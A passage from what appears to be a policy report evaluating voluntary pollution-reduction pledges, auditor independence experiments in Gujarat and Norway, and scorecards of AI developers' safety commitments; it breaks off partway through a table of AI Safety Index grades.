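Firms were more likely to be members if they had poor scores, were large or well known, or operated in dirtier sectors. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for all differences between firms that stayed constant over the period, but that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during that time. There is therefore no sign that membership helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look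 dirtier.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period, and the pace picked up after 1990. The acceleration came from companies outside the association, while members kept improving at about their old rate, so the industry-wide trend does not prove that the association's code worked. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned public attention towards non-members, but 33/50 and the expected air regulations fell in the same years and could also explain the acceleration.

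Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, who also studied 33/50, and Stephen Finger tried to correct for the fact that dirtier firms joined Responsible Care. They explain their main instrument in a draft of their study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure does not directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana. The features of Dow's other plants can therefore predict whether Dow is a member without otherwise affecting pollution at the Louisiana plant. The method fails if Dow also uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

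The draft covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a simple regression, members' plants had over 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than other plants. After the correction, the difference shrank to between 3% and 5% and was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% lower to 12% higher, so any reduction from membership was probably small. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme, a statistically significant result. Pollution in the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing between three and four years of normal progress.

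An estimate that changes this much between versions is weak evidence on its own. The plain averages also conflict with it. According to the draft, average pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000, but by only 2.6% a year at other plants. A few extremely dirty plants dominate those averages, whereas the regressions measure percentage changes and so give small plants as much weight as large ones. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did find that membership had a better effect at dirtier plants, where shared techniques may have helped. The code may have done some good where pollution was worst and none at the typical plant. But they found a significant reduction in only 77 of the yearly observations of members' plants, compared with a significant increase in 2,459.

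### Responsible Care after outside certification

The association overhauled the code in 2002. The programme's vice president said that it was taking such criticism seriously and had brought in third-party verification, according to *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a report on Lenox's research in the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper. From 2005, members had to be certified by an outside auditor.

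This allowed researchers to compare the same code with and without an outside check. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared the emissions of members and non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible average effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied the frequency and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found no significant average effect.

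Certification may have had some effect despite these results. Members knew about it well before 2005 and may have made improvements early, which would shrink the measured change. Serious accidents are also rare, so even a useful reduction could be hard to detect.

What the auditors examined may matter more. Harrison notes in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* that audits under the Canadian version of Responsible Care checked only whether a facility had every part of the management system, not how much it polluted. The American auditors likewise certified plants against a technical standard, RC14000. A plant with complete procedures could pass such an audit even if its emissions were rising. The auditor's independence also matters, and randomised experiments have tested its effect directly.

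The American Chemistry Council still publishes its own results, and its choice of measure can change from year to year. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports a 45% fall in members' sulphur oxide emissions since 2017. The 2025 edition reports a 39% fall in sulphur oxide emissions *intensity*, which normally means emissions per unit of output. The new figure is less flattering, so the association probably did not switch to look better, but readers cannot tell from the two sheets alone whether total emissions rose or fell in between. The scheme's third-party audits, which cover nearly 1,200 facilities, do not solve this problem.

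### Greenhouse gas reductions that companies chose to report

Unlike the TRI, to which Responsible Care's members had to report, the US Department of Energy's greenhouse gas registry let companies choose what to report. Congress set up the registry in section 1605(b) of the Energy Policy Act of 1992. According to the Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2005), the law allowed companies to report reductions achieved by any method, including plant closures and cuts that other laws already required.

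A company could report on the whole business or on individual projects. It could measure a reduction against its emissions in any year from 1987 to 1990, against the average of those years, or against a hypothetical baseline of its own. Suppose a power company has three plants and installs more efficient equipment at one of them, plant B.

| Million tons of carbon dioxide | Baseline | Reporting year | Change |
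|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 4.0 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| Plant B | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Plant C | 2.5 | 3.2 | +0.7 |
| **Whole company** | **10.0** | **11.0** | **+1.0** |

If the company reports only plant B, the registry shows a reduction of 500,000 tons, although the company's total emissions have risen by a million. Part of the cut at plant B may have come from moving production to plant A. The company can also claim reductions against a hypothetical baseline. If it estimates that plant C would have emitted 3.6 million tons without better maintenance, it can claim another 400,000 tons there, even though that plant's emissions rose. All the figures in the report may be correct.

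Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared electric utilities' reports to the registry with their actual emissions. Participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions rose, and non-participants' emissions fell. In an earlier version of the study, described in the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), the researchers checked 550 voluntary reports using the detailed fuel data that utilities must file with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Emissions had actually increased in 323 cases. Lyon said that the companies weren't lying but were taking advantage of lax and inconsistent rules.

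The projects may have helped even though emissions rose, since participants tended to be large utilities facing growing demand and might have emitted even more without them. A hypothetical baseline is meant to estimate what would have happened without the projects, but the company chose its own. Carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of electricity, is a fairer test because it allows for growth. Kim and Lyon found that participation had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity. Other researchers have judged the registry more favourably, including Pizer, Morgenstern and Shih, whose 2010 study found some support for its effectiveness.

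By 1999, 100 power companies had reported emissions reductions from more than 450 projects. In Senate testimony, the NRDC, an environmental group, compared these reductions with the industry's actual annual emissions, which had risen by 20.3%, or 420 million tons, since 1990.

Companies also had a reason to report their greenhouse gas reductions, because these might one day be worth money. Lewis (2025), in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*, quotes a 2002 White House promise of transferable credits for companies that could show real reductions. In 2005 the Department of Energy concluded that it had no authority to award the credits.

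In 2006 the department tightened the rules, requiring companies that wanted to register their reductions to report on their whole business. The regulations in the eCFR still allow other companies to report only selected parts of their operations, gases or sources. In May 2025 the department proposed to scrap the reporting and verification rules. Selective disclosure also occurs outside this registry, and *Corporate Omissions* (2026) identifies it as a major source of bias in corporate carbon data today.

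Kim and Lyon argued that only compulsory reporting to a common standard would stop companies from using the figures this way. Such reporting would make the figures less misleading but would not necessarily reduce emissions. Matisoff (2011), in *Which Type of Sunlight is the Best Disinfectant?*, compared power plants in American states that required carbon reporting with similar plants elsewhere and found that the requirement had no effect on carbon intensity. Plants whose owners answered the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary questionnaire backed by investors, lowered their carbon intensity. Neither scheme changed total emissions. Managers who were already improving efficiency may have been more willing to answer the questionnaire, and fuel costs gave power companies a reason to save carbon even without disclosure.

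### Why a threat of regulation could make a pledge work

None of these schemes explains why a company would pay for a reduction that it could avoid. The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli offered an answer in 1998: companies will make real cuts under a voluntary agreement if they expect something more expensive without one. In a simplified form of their argument, a company accepts an agreement to cut a tons of pollution if

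C_V(a) ≤ p × C_R

where C_V(a) is the cost of making the cut in its own way, C_R is the cost of complying with the regulation that might otherwise follow, and p is the probability that it does follow.

Suppose a regulation would force a company to cut 100 tons at a cost of $10 million, and has a 30% chance of passing. The company's expected cost is $3 million. If it can make cuts for $60,000 a ton by choosing its own method, it will agree to cut up to 50 tons. If the regulator waits for the law, it can expect a cut of only 30 tons (30% of 100), so both sides gain from an agreement between 30 and 50 tons. Where they settle depends on who bargains better. If the chance of regulation drops to 5%, the company won't agree to cut more than about 8 tons.

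So a voluntary agreement can achieve more than a weak prospect of regulation would, but still much less than the regulation itself. The argument also works best for a single company. When regulation threatens a whole industry, each company would prefer that the others make the cuts needed to prevent it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a 2008 model by Dawson and Segerson in which enough companies cut anyway, because they would lose the most if the agreement collapsed, while the rest benefit without cutting. Someone must also be able to check whether the cuts happened, and Alberini and Segerson argued in 2002 that a threat works better with reliable monitoring.

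Harrison cites a European Commission survey in which about two thirds of industry respondents named avoiding or postponing regulation as the main benefit of voluntary agreements. Companies can also pledge less than they are already doing. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2007), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*, give the example of a climate pledge by German industry that amounted to a 1.3% cut a year, although the industry had averaged cuts of 2.3% a year from 1970 to 1993.

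The nuclear industry is the usual example of a threat that worked. American nuclear operators run their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox describe two occasions when the institute passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents and called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". But the industry had few companies and little competition between them, which makes cooperation easier. The industry also had no obvious group of non-members to compare with the institute's members.

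### Metal finishers facing a wastewater rule

Brouhle and two EPA economists, Griffiths and Wolverton, tested the argument on the Strategic Goals Program for metal finishers, the companies that plate and coat metal parts. The EPA and several trade groups ran the programme from 1998 to 2002. Since 1995 the EPA had been threatening the industry with strict new limits on wastewater. Facilities that joined promised, among other things, to halve their water use, cut their TRI releases of organic chemicals by 90% and halve the metals they released to air and water. The baseline was 1992, six years before the programme began. About 550 facilities had joined by the end.

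The programme had more structure than 33/50. A separate resource centre surveyed participants every year, determined which goals each had met and let them compare themselves with other members. It didn't give the EPA data that identified individual facilities, so the agency could not have used the results to single out those that were falling behind.

Brouhle and colleagues found no robust evidence that joining the programme reduced emissions, whether or not emissions were weighted by toxicity. A greater threat of regulation, as they measured it, was associated with lower emissions among both participants and non-participants. In a 2009 update of the paper, participants still did no better than non-participants at first, but made greater progress in the programme's later years.

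This fits Segerson and Miceli's argument only in part. The threat seems to have mattered, but the results don't show that companies needed a voluntary programme to respond to it. If the whole industry cuts pollution to head off a law, comparing joiners with non-joiners will show no effect of joining, even if neither the threat nor the programme would have worked without the other. The study also measured emissions to air, while the main threatened rule dealt with wastewater, so it may have missed the cuts the rule was most likely to cause.

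In 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule, and their trade association called the exemption "the achievement of a generation". There was no clear evidence that the voluntary programme had achieved what the rule would have.

### Ohio's letters to its largest polluters

Officials who ran 33/50 believed that their letters had influenced companies that never joined. Ohio's Tox-Minus Initiative later provided a better chance to check this. In September 2007 the state's environmental agency, unhappy with Ohio's high rank in the TRI, invited 100 of the largest emitters to join and gave them a month to reply. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, a working paper by the EPA economists Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), reports that 44 of the 100 joined, as did 9 facilities that the state had not invited.

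Participants set their own five-year goals, as in 33/50, and had to send in annual progress reports. All 53 contributed to the first, but only 42 to the second. The state promised publicity and technical help, and assured facilities that its advisers would not tell inspectors what they saw.

Griffiths and colleagues compared TRI air emissions before and after the invitations, using data from 2003 to 2012. They matched facilities that had similar characteristics before the programme, then measured

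effect = (change at treated facilities) − (change at comparison facilities).

The effects of joining and of being invited were estimated separately, then combined. Air emissions fell significantly after facilities were invited, whether or not they joined. Joining appeared to have an additional effect on pollutants covered by the Clean Air Act, which participants cut by significantly more than non-participants.

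A letter telling a plant manager that the company is on the state's list of top polluters could plausibly prompt it to cut pollution, even if it makes no pledge. Such a letter costs very little to send. If that happened, comparing joiners with invited companies that declined would miss most of the programme's effect, in Ohio and perhaps in 33/50 too.

But this evidence has the same weakness as Innes and Sam's estimate for 33/50. It measures absolute emissions, and the state invited facilities because they were large. A recession that cut every facility's emissions by the same percentage would therefore cause larger absolute falls at the invited facilities, which would look like an effect of the invitation. The years after the invitations did include a deep recession. Matching reduces this problem but can't fully remove it when most of the largest emitters were invited.

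### State programmes that reduced releases

The best evidence that a voluntary approach can work comes from schemes that did not ask for pledges. From 1984, many American states set up pollution prevention programmes that offered factories some mix of technical advice, training, grants and awards, without requiring them to cut pollution. Some also charged a fee for each TRI filing or fined companies that failed to report.

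In *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 and estimated the effect of state voluntary programmes by using differences in when they started. On average, a state programme reduced a factory's annual releases by 11% to 15%. Because states decided whether to adopt a programme, the estimate avoids the selection effect of companies choosing to join. States that adopted these programmes may also have been getting tougher on pollution in other ways, which Bui and Kapon tried to allow for by separating out chemicals under formal regulation.

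Technical help reduced releases only of chemicals that no other rule controlled, presumably because factories already had to deal with the rest. Filing fees and non-reporting penalties affected releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor, roughly as expected from Alberini and Segerson's argument about monitoring. Knowledge also spread to factories in other states, mostly within the same industry rather than between neighbours.

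Some of the response to fees may reflect changes in what factories reported rather than in what they released, because a fee that rose with the number of chemicals reported gave factories just above a reporting threshold a reason to drop below it. The study also covers only factories that reported in every year, so it leaves out those that closed, opened or dropped out of the TRI, which may have responded differently.

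### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | Data source for the evaluation | Outside check | Sanction or threat | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | TRI | None | No sanction; air regulation expected | Disputed; probably modest |
| Responsible Care before certification | TRI | None required | Expulsion possible but unused | No benefit found; 15.9% more pollution in one study |
| Responsible Care with certification | TRI | Auditors certify management systems | Loss of membership possible | No discernible average effect on emissions or accidents |
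| 1605(b) registry | Company reports, tested against compulsory fuel data | None required in the early years | None | No significant effect on carbon intensity |
| Strategic Goals Program | TRI | Resource centre tracked members' surveys | No sanction; wastewater rule threatened | No robust effect at first; some later |
| Tox-Minus | TRI | None | None | Lower air emissions at invited facilities, joined or not |
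| State prevention programmes | TRI | Varied by state | Fines for not reporting in some states | Releases 11% to 15% lower |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Case study | Government regulator | Regulator can shut a plant | Judged highly successful; no comparison group |

On this evidence, 33/50 was fairly typical and did at least as well as most other schemes that relied on companies to join. The more favourable results come from schemes where a regulator could act, or where the government wrote to particular polluters or gave them practical help.

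The table cannot isolate the effect of sanctions or outside checks, because it has only eight rows and the schemes differ in several ways at once. The nuclear institute had a regulator with real power, but its industry was also unusually small and sheltered. The state programmes combined penalties with free advice. Only Responsible Care changed one feature while keeping its name and most of its members, but the association replaced its management codes at about the same time. No scheme in the table combined an independent measurement of emissions with a penalty and a group of similar companies outside the scheme, so nobody knows how well that combination would have worked.

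The schemes in the table are also an unusual sample, because economists can only evaluate programmes with usable data. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require companies to report the results of their monitoring and 47 did not require any monitoring. Such agreements may have worked better or worse than the schemes in the table, but there is no way to find out. Judged by its own reports, the greenhouse gas registry was a success, and economists could check this only because utilities had to file fuel data with another agency.

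## Experiments on independent auditing

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat combined independent measurements, penalties and a comparison group, which none of the voluntary schemes did. The law required the plants to have audits, so the experiment tested what a more independent check adds, not the effect of a voluntary pledge. A lottery decided which plants got the more independent audits, which avoids the selection effect that complicates the 33/50 studies.

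### Auditors who worked for the plants they checked

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court created India's first system of outside environmental audits, because government inspections seemed to be failing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system worked before the paper's experiment. A plant with high pollution potential had to hire a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The firm then sent a yearly report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant without a report could lose its water and electricity.

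The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for a false report. But each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. An auditor who reported a violation could lose the client, while one known to be lenient could expect more work. Financial auditors and credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly.

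Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up, and lost.

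### The new system

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, 240 plants stayed under the ordinary system and 233 moved to a new one, which made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
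3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and always unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The accuracy score for each pollutant was

(auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings.

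The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and dividing by it puts pollutants with different units on one scale. If an auditor reported 140 units, the college found 240 and the standard deviation was 100, the score would be −1. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced visits to a sample of plants audited under the ordinary system. The researchers kept these results from the regulator and did not use them to set anyone's pay. They could then compare auditors' reports with a second measurement in both groups.

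### Reports just below the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just under the limit.

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
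|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Bunching like this can occur even when auditors report honestly. Plants might run their filters just hard enough to stay legal, or officials might have set the limit where most plants could barely meet it. In either case the repeat measurements would have bunched too, but they varied widely, with more very low readings and more illegal ones than the auditors had reported. Some auditors had apparently written down a safe-looking number even for clean plants, since that was cheaper than measuring. The digit tests on American release reports can raise this kind of suspicion, but confirming it takes a second measurement.

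In the repeat measurements across all pollutants, about 56% of readings under the ordinary system were within the limit, while the auditors reported about 85%. Under the new system this 29-point gap shrank by 81%, to about 5 points. False reporting became much less common but did not end, as the 39% in the table shows.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

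A plant in Gujarat could be closed for a reading above the limit, so plant operators there had a much stronger reason to want a false reading than American companies filing TRI forms. These results therefore do not mean that TRI forms are equally unreliable.

### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution; the reduction in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, gives a combined reduction of 28% for air and water pollutants, which makes the air result seem more certain than it was.

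A few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated effect dropped to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a history of violations. Their argument is reasonable, but the size of the effect is less certain than the improvement in reporting.

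The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Many plants were so far over the limit that they could cut pollution a lot and still break the law. One measure of pollution was biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that organic waste in water uses up. It averaged 191 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment elsewhere, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams, which is more than the entire limit, but would leave the average plant at nearly five times the legal level.

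The dirtiest plants made almost all of the pollution cuts, probably because an accurate report put them at the greatest risk of a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution below 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% of cases where they found it above ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that both numbers rest on strong assumptions.

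### A package of changes

Every plant under the new system received all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and pay for accuracy each contributed. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

The researchers also expected each change to depend on the others. Without repeat measurements, auditors could take a higher fee without doing the work it paid for. Without random assignment, they would still need to please the plants that might rehire them. And if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip it.

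The evidence on the separate parts of the new system is weaker. When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. Audit firms that the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the ordinary system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too. But the researchers did not randomise when accuracy pay began or when the colleges checked firms, so something else could have caused either result.

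Gujarat changed its rules in 2015, and according to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random across the state and plants pay a fixed price. India's national audit rules of 2025 are harder to judge. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that they assign projects at random and bar auditors with financial or family links to the company. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave fees to future government guidelines. Banning other financial ties does little to reduce the conflict of interest if the company still chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

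### Random inspections in Norway and Gujarat

Norway's environmental regulator randomised its audits. In 2007 it began to enforce rules on hazardous substances in goods such as electronics, toys and building products. About 2,000 companies imported such goods from Asia, and the agency had little idea which ones broke the rules, so it chose whom to audit largely by lot. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, analysed the 534 audits the agency carried out from 2007 to 2010. In 114 of them an official visited the company and filled in a form about its products and its handling of hazardous waste, while in the other 420 the company filled in the same form and posted it back.

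The agency found at least one violation in 54% of the visits but only 30% of the self-audits. Violations should have been about equally common in both groups, so the self-audits seem to have missed four out of every nine companies that a visit would have caught. (Telle describes the difference as "80 percent fewer", but 30 is 44% less than 54.)

Some of these companies may not have understood the rules well enough to notice they were breaking them. The 2012 paper calls the gap evasive reporting, while the version Telle published in 2013 calls it under-reporting, which is fairer to the companies. The agency also recorded only whether there was a violation, not how serious it was, so the unreported violations could have been mostly minor.

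Audits also improved later behaviour. Among companies audited the year before, 26% had a violation, compared with 41% of those that had not been audited. A visit lowered the rate by 28 percentage points and a self-audit by 12. The agency also told randomly chosen companies by letter that audits would become more frequent, but this had no detectable effect. Telle attributes this to the agency usually responding to a first violation with a warning, so a company could safely wait until it was caught.

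Ohio's letters to its largest polluters appeared to work better, but they invited companies to join a programme rather than announcing more audits. The Norwegian result is also more reliable, because it comes from a lottery.

More inspections did little in Gujarat either. In an experiment that ran alongside the audit study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When officials chose which plants to visit, they inspected half of them less than once a year and those they expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated with a model that these targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as random ones. A lottery is therefore a good way to choose a plant's auditor, because it breaks the commercial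 tie between them, but a poor way to choose which plants to inspect if officials already have some idea where the problems are.

In a later experiment in Surat, the regulator required continuous monitors at 318 coal-burning plants. It then placed 162 of them, chosen at random, in a market where they needed permits for their emissions and paid a fine for any shortfall. The other 156 stayed under the ordinary rules, which did not let officials use the monitors' readings as the legal basis for a penalty. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* that the plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the others. Monitoring alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups had to have monitors. However, the market also turned out to have a stricter overall limit, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the fines.

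### What AI developers would need for the same result

Gujarat's auditors measured pollutants against numerical limits, whereas many of the thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks are hard to express as a number. An auditor could check a promise that a model's safeguards will block 99% of a fixed set of requests for help with biological weapons, but would have nothing to measure if the developer promised only to keep risks "acceptable". Checking that a company has the right procedures is easier, but in the chemical industry that kind of certification had no discernible average effect on emissions.

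A second team would also have to be able to repeat the measurement. In Gujarat the colleges sampled the same pollutants at the same points, typically ten days after the auditor. To repeat a test of an AI model, the second team would need the same model version, safeguards and test instructions, all of which a developer might have changed within ten days. Surprise is important too. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls harder on the day. For an unannounced test of an AI model, the developer would have to grant access before knowing what the testers planned to do.

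Finally, a regulator would have to act on the findings. Gujarat's worst polluters feared accurate audits because the regulator actually cut off plants' electricity. The commitment of September 2026 gives that role to each company's board. A board might act on a bad report to protect the company from lawsuits or embarrassment, but these experiments did not test whether one would. The companies are also supposed to hire the auditors themselves, as Gujarat's plants did under the system that failed.

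Gujarat's solution would be difficult to copy with so few AI developers, and randomly assigning auditors achieves little if only two or three firms are competent to do the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as is probably the case with AI. They also note that a few large auditors may have more reason to protect their reputations, even when clients pay them, but that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

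## Scores of AI developers' pledges based on public documents

Until outside auditors start work, the evidence on whether AI developers keep their pledges comes mostly from what the companies publish. Several groups have scored the developers on these documents. The scores make companies easier to compare, but they measure disclosure at least as much as conduct, and none covers the period before the first pledges.

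### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored each of the 16 White House signatories 1 or 0 on 30 indicators, which are phrases taken from the commitments. A company earned a 1 only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it was doing what the phrase described. The researchers counted material that the company itself had chosen to release, such as blog posts, technical reports and product policies, but not leaks or press reports.

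Two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and phrase. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people giving scores of one at random, in the same proportion, would agree about half the time, so the agreement is decent but not impressive. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

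| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find vulnerabilities | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The 92% average is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Excluding this commitment, the overall average would be 47%.

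The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, and either one is the lowest score. The averages differ because the text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, while the tables give it full marks.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum publishes guidance on meeting voluntary commitments, so membership may have helped. But its members at the time were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which could afford large safety teams anyway. Comparing companies that joined 33/50 with those that didn't raises the same selection problem.

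### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A company could score 0 by guarding its model weights well without saying so publicly, or score 1 by publishing a good access policy and then ignoring it. The 53% therefore doesn't measure how many promises the companies kept, and the true share could be higher or lower.

A score of zero is hardest to interpret for weight protection. Publishing details of a company's defences could help a thief, and some signatories largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, which shows that some disclosure is possible. That seems right, but a statement that only certain staff can access the weights reveals little about how hard they would be to steal.

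A score of zero is more damaging for public reporting, because this was the only commitment that promised publication. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to promote them. Only five of the 16 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations. A company might still have a defence, because the commitments covered only models more powerful than earlier ones, and the researchers scored each company's flagship model, which may not have met that condition.

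Some companies disagree with the researchers about what the pledges require. Meta considers that it met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, but the researchers counted only information shared beyond what was already public. The commitment is worded loosely enough that Meta's reading is not unreasonable. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but got no point because it had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

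The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The White House scores cover a single point in time, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index has measured companies' openness three times, though it does not test any particular pledge. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover topics including training data sources, water use, risk evaluations and whistleblower protection. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14.

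The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Both changes were partly due to the method. In 2023 the index team searched for information that was already public. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, in which they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The companies had become more open, but they had not necessarily changed how they built or tested their models.

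In 2025 the team rewrote many of the indicators and added companies, so a company could lose points without withdrawing anything. The added companies can't explain all of the fall, since scores also dropped at Amazon (by 2 points), Anthropic (5), Google (6), OpenAI (14), Meta (29) and Mistral (37). *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and gives the same warning about the new criteria. In a few cases, companies clearly disclosed less than before. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

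Before publishing the first edition, the team sent each company its scores to rebut. For the latest edition, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. A low score can therefore mean that a company put little effort into the index, which is a fair objection to treating the score as a measure of secrecy.

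### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies on expert judgement instead of yes-or-no indicators. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then graded companies in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The overall score averages the six area grades on the American scale, where 4.0 is an A, 2.0 a C and 0 an F.

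The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025). The last two columns show which companies signed the Seoul commitments and which had published a safety framework by June 2026.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Signed at Seoul | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Yes | Yes |
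| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Yes | Yes |
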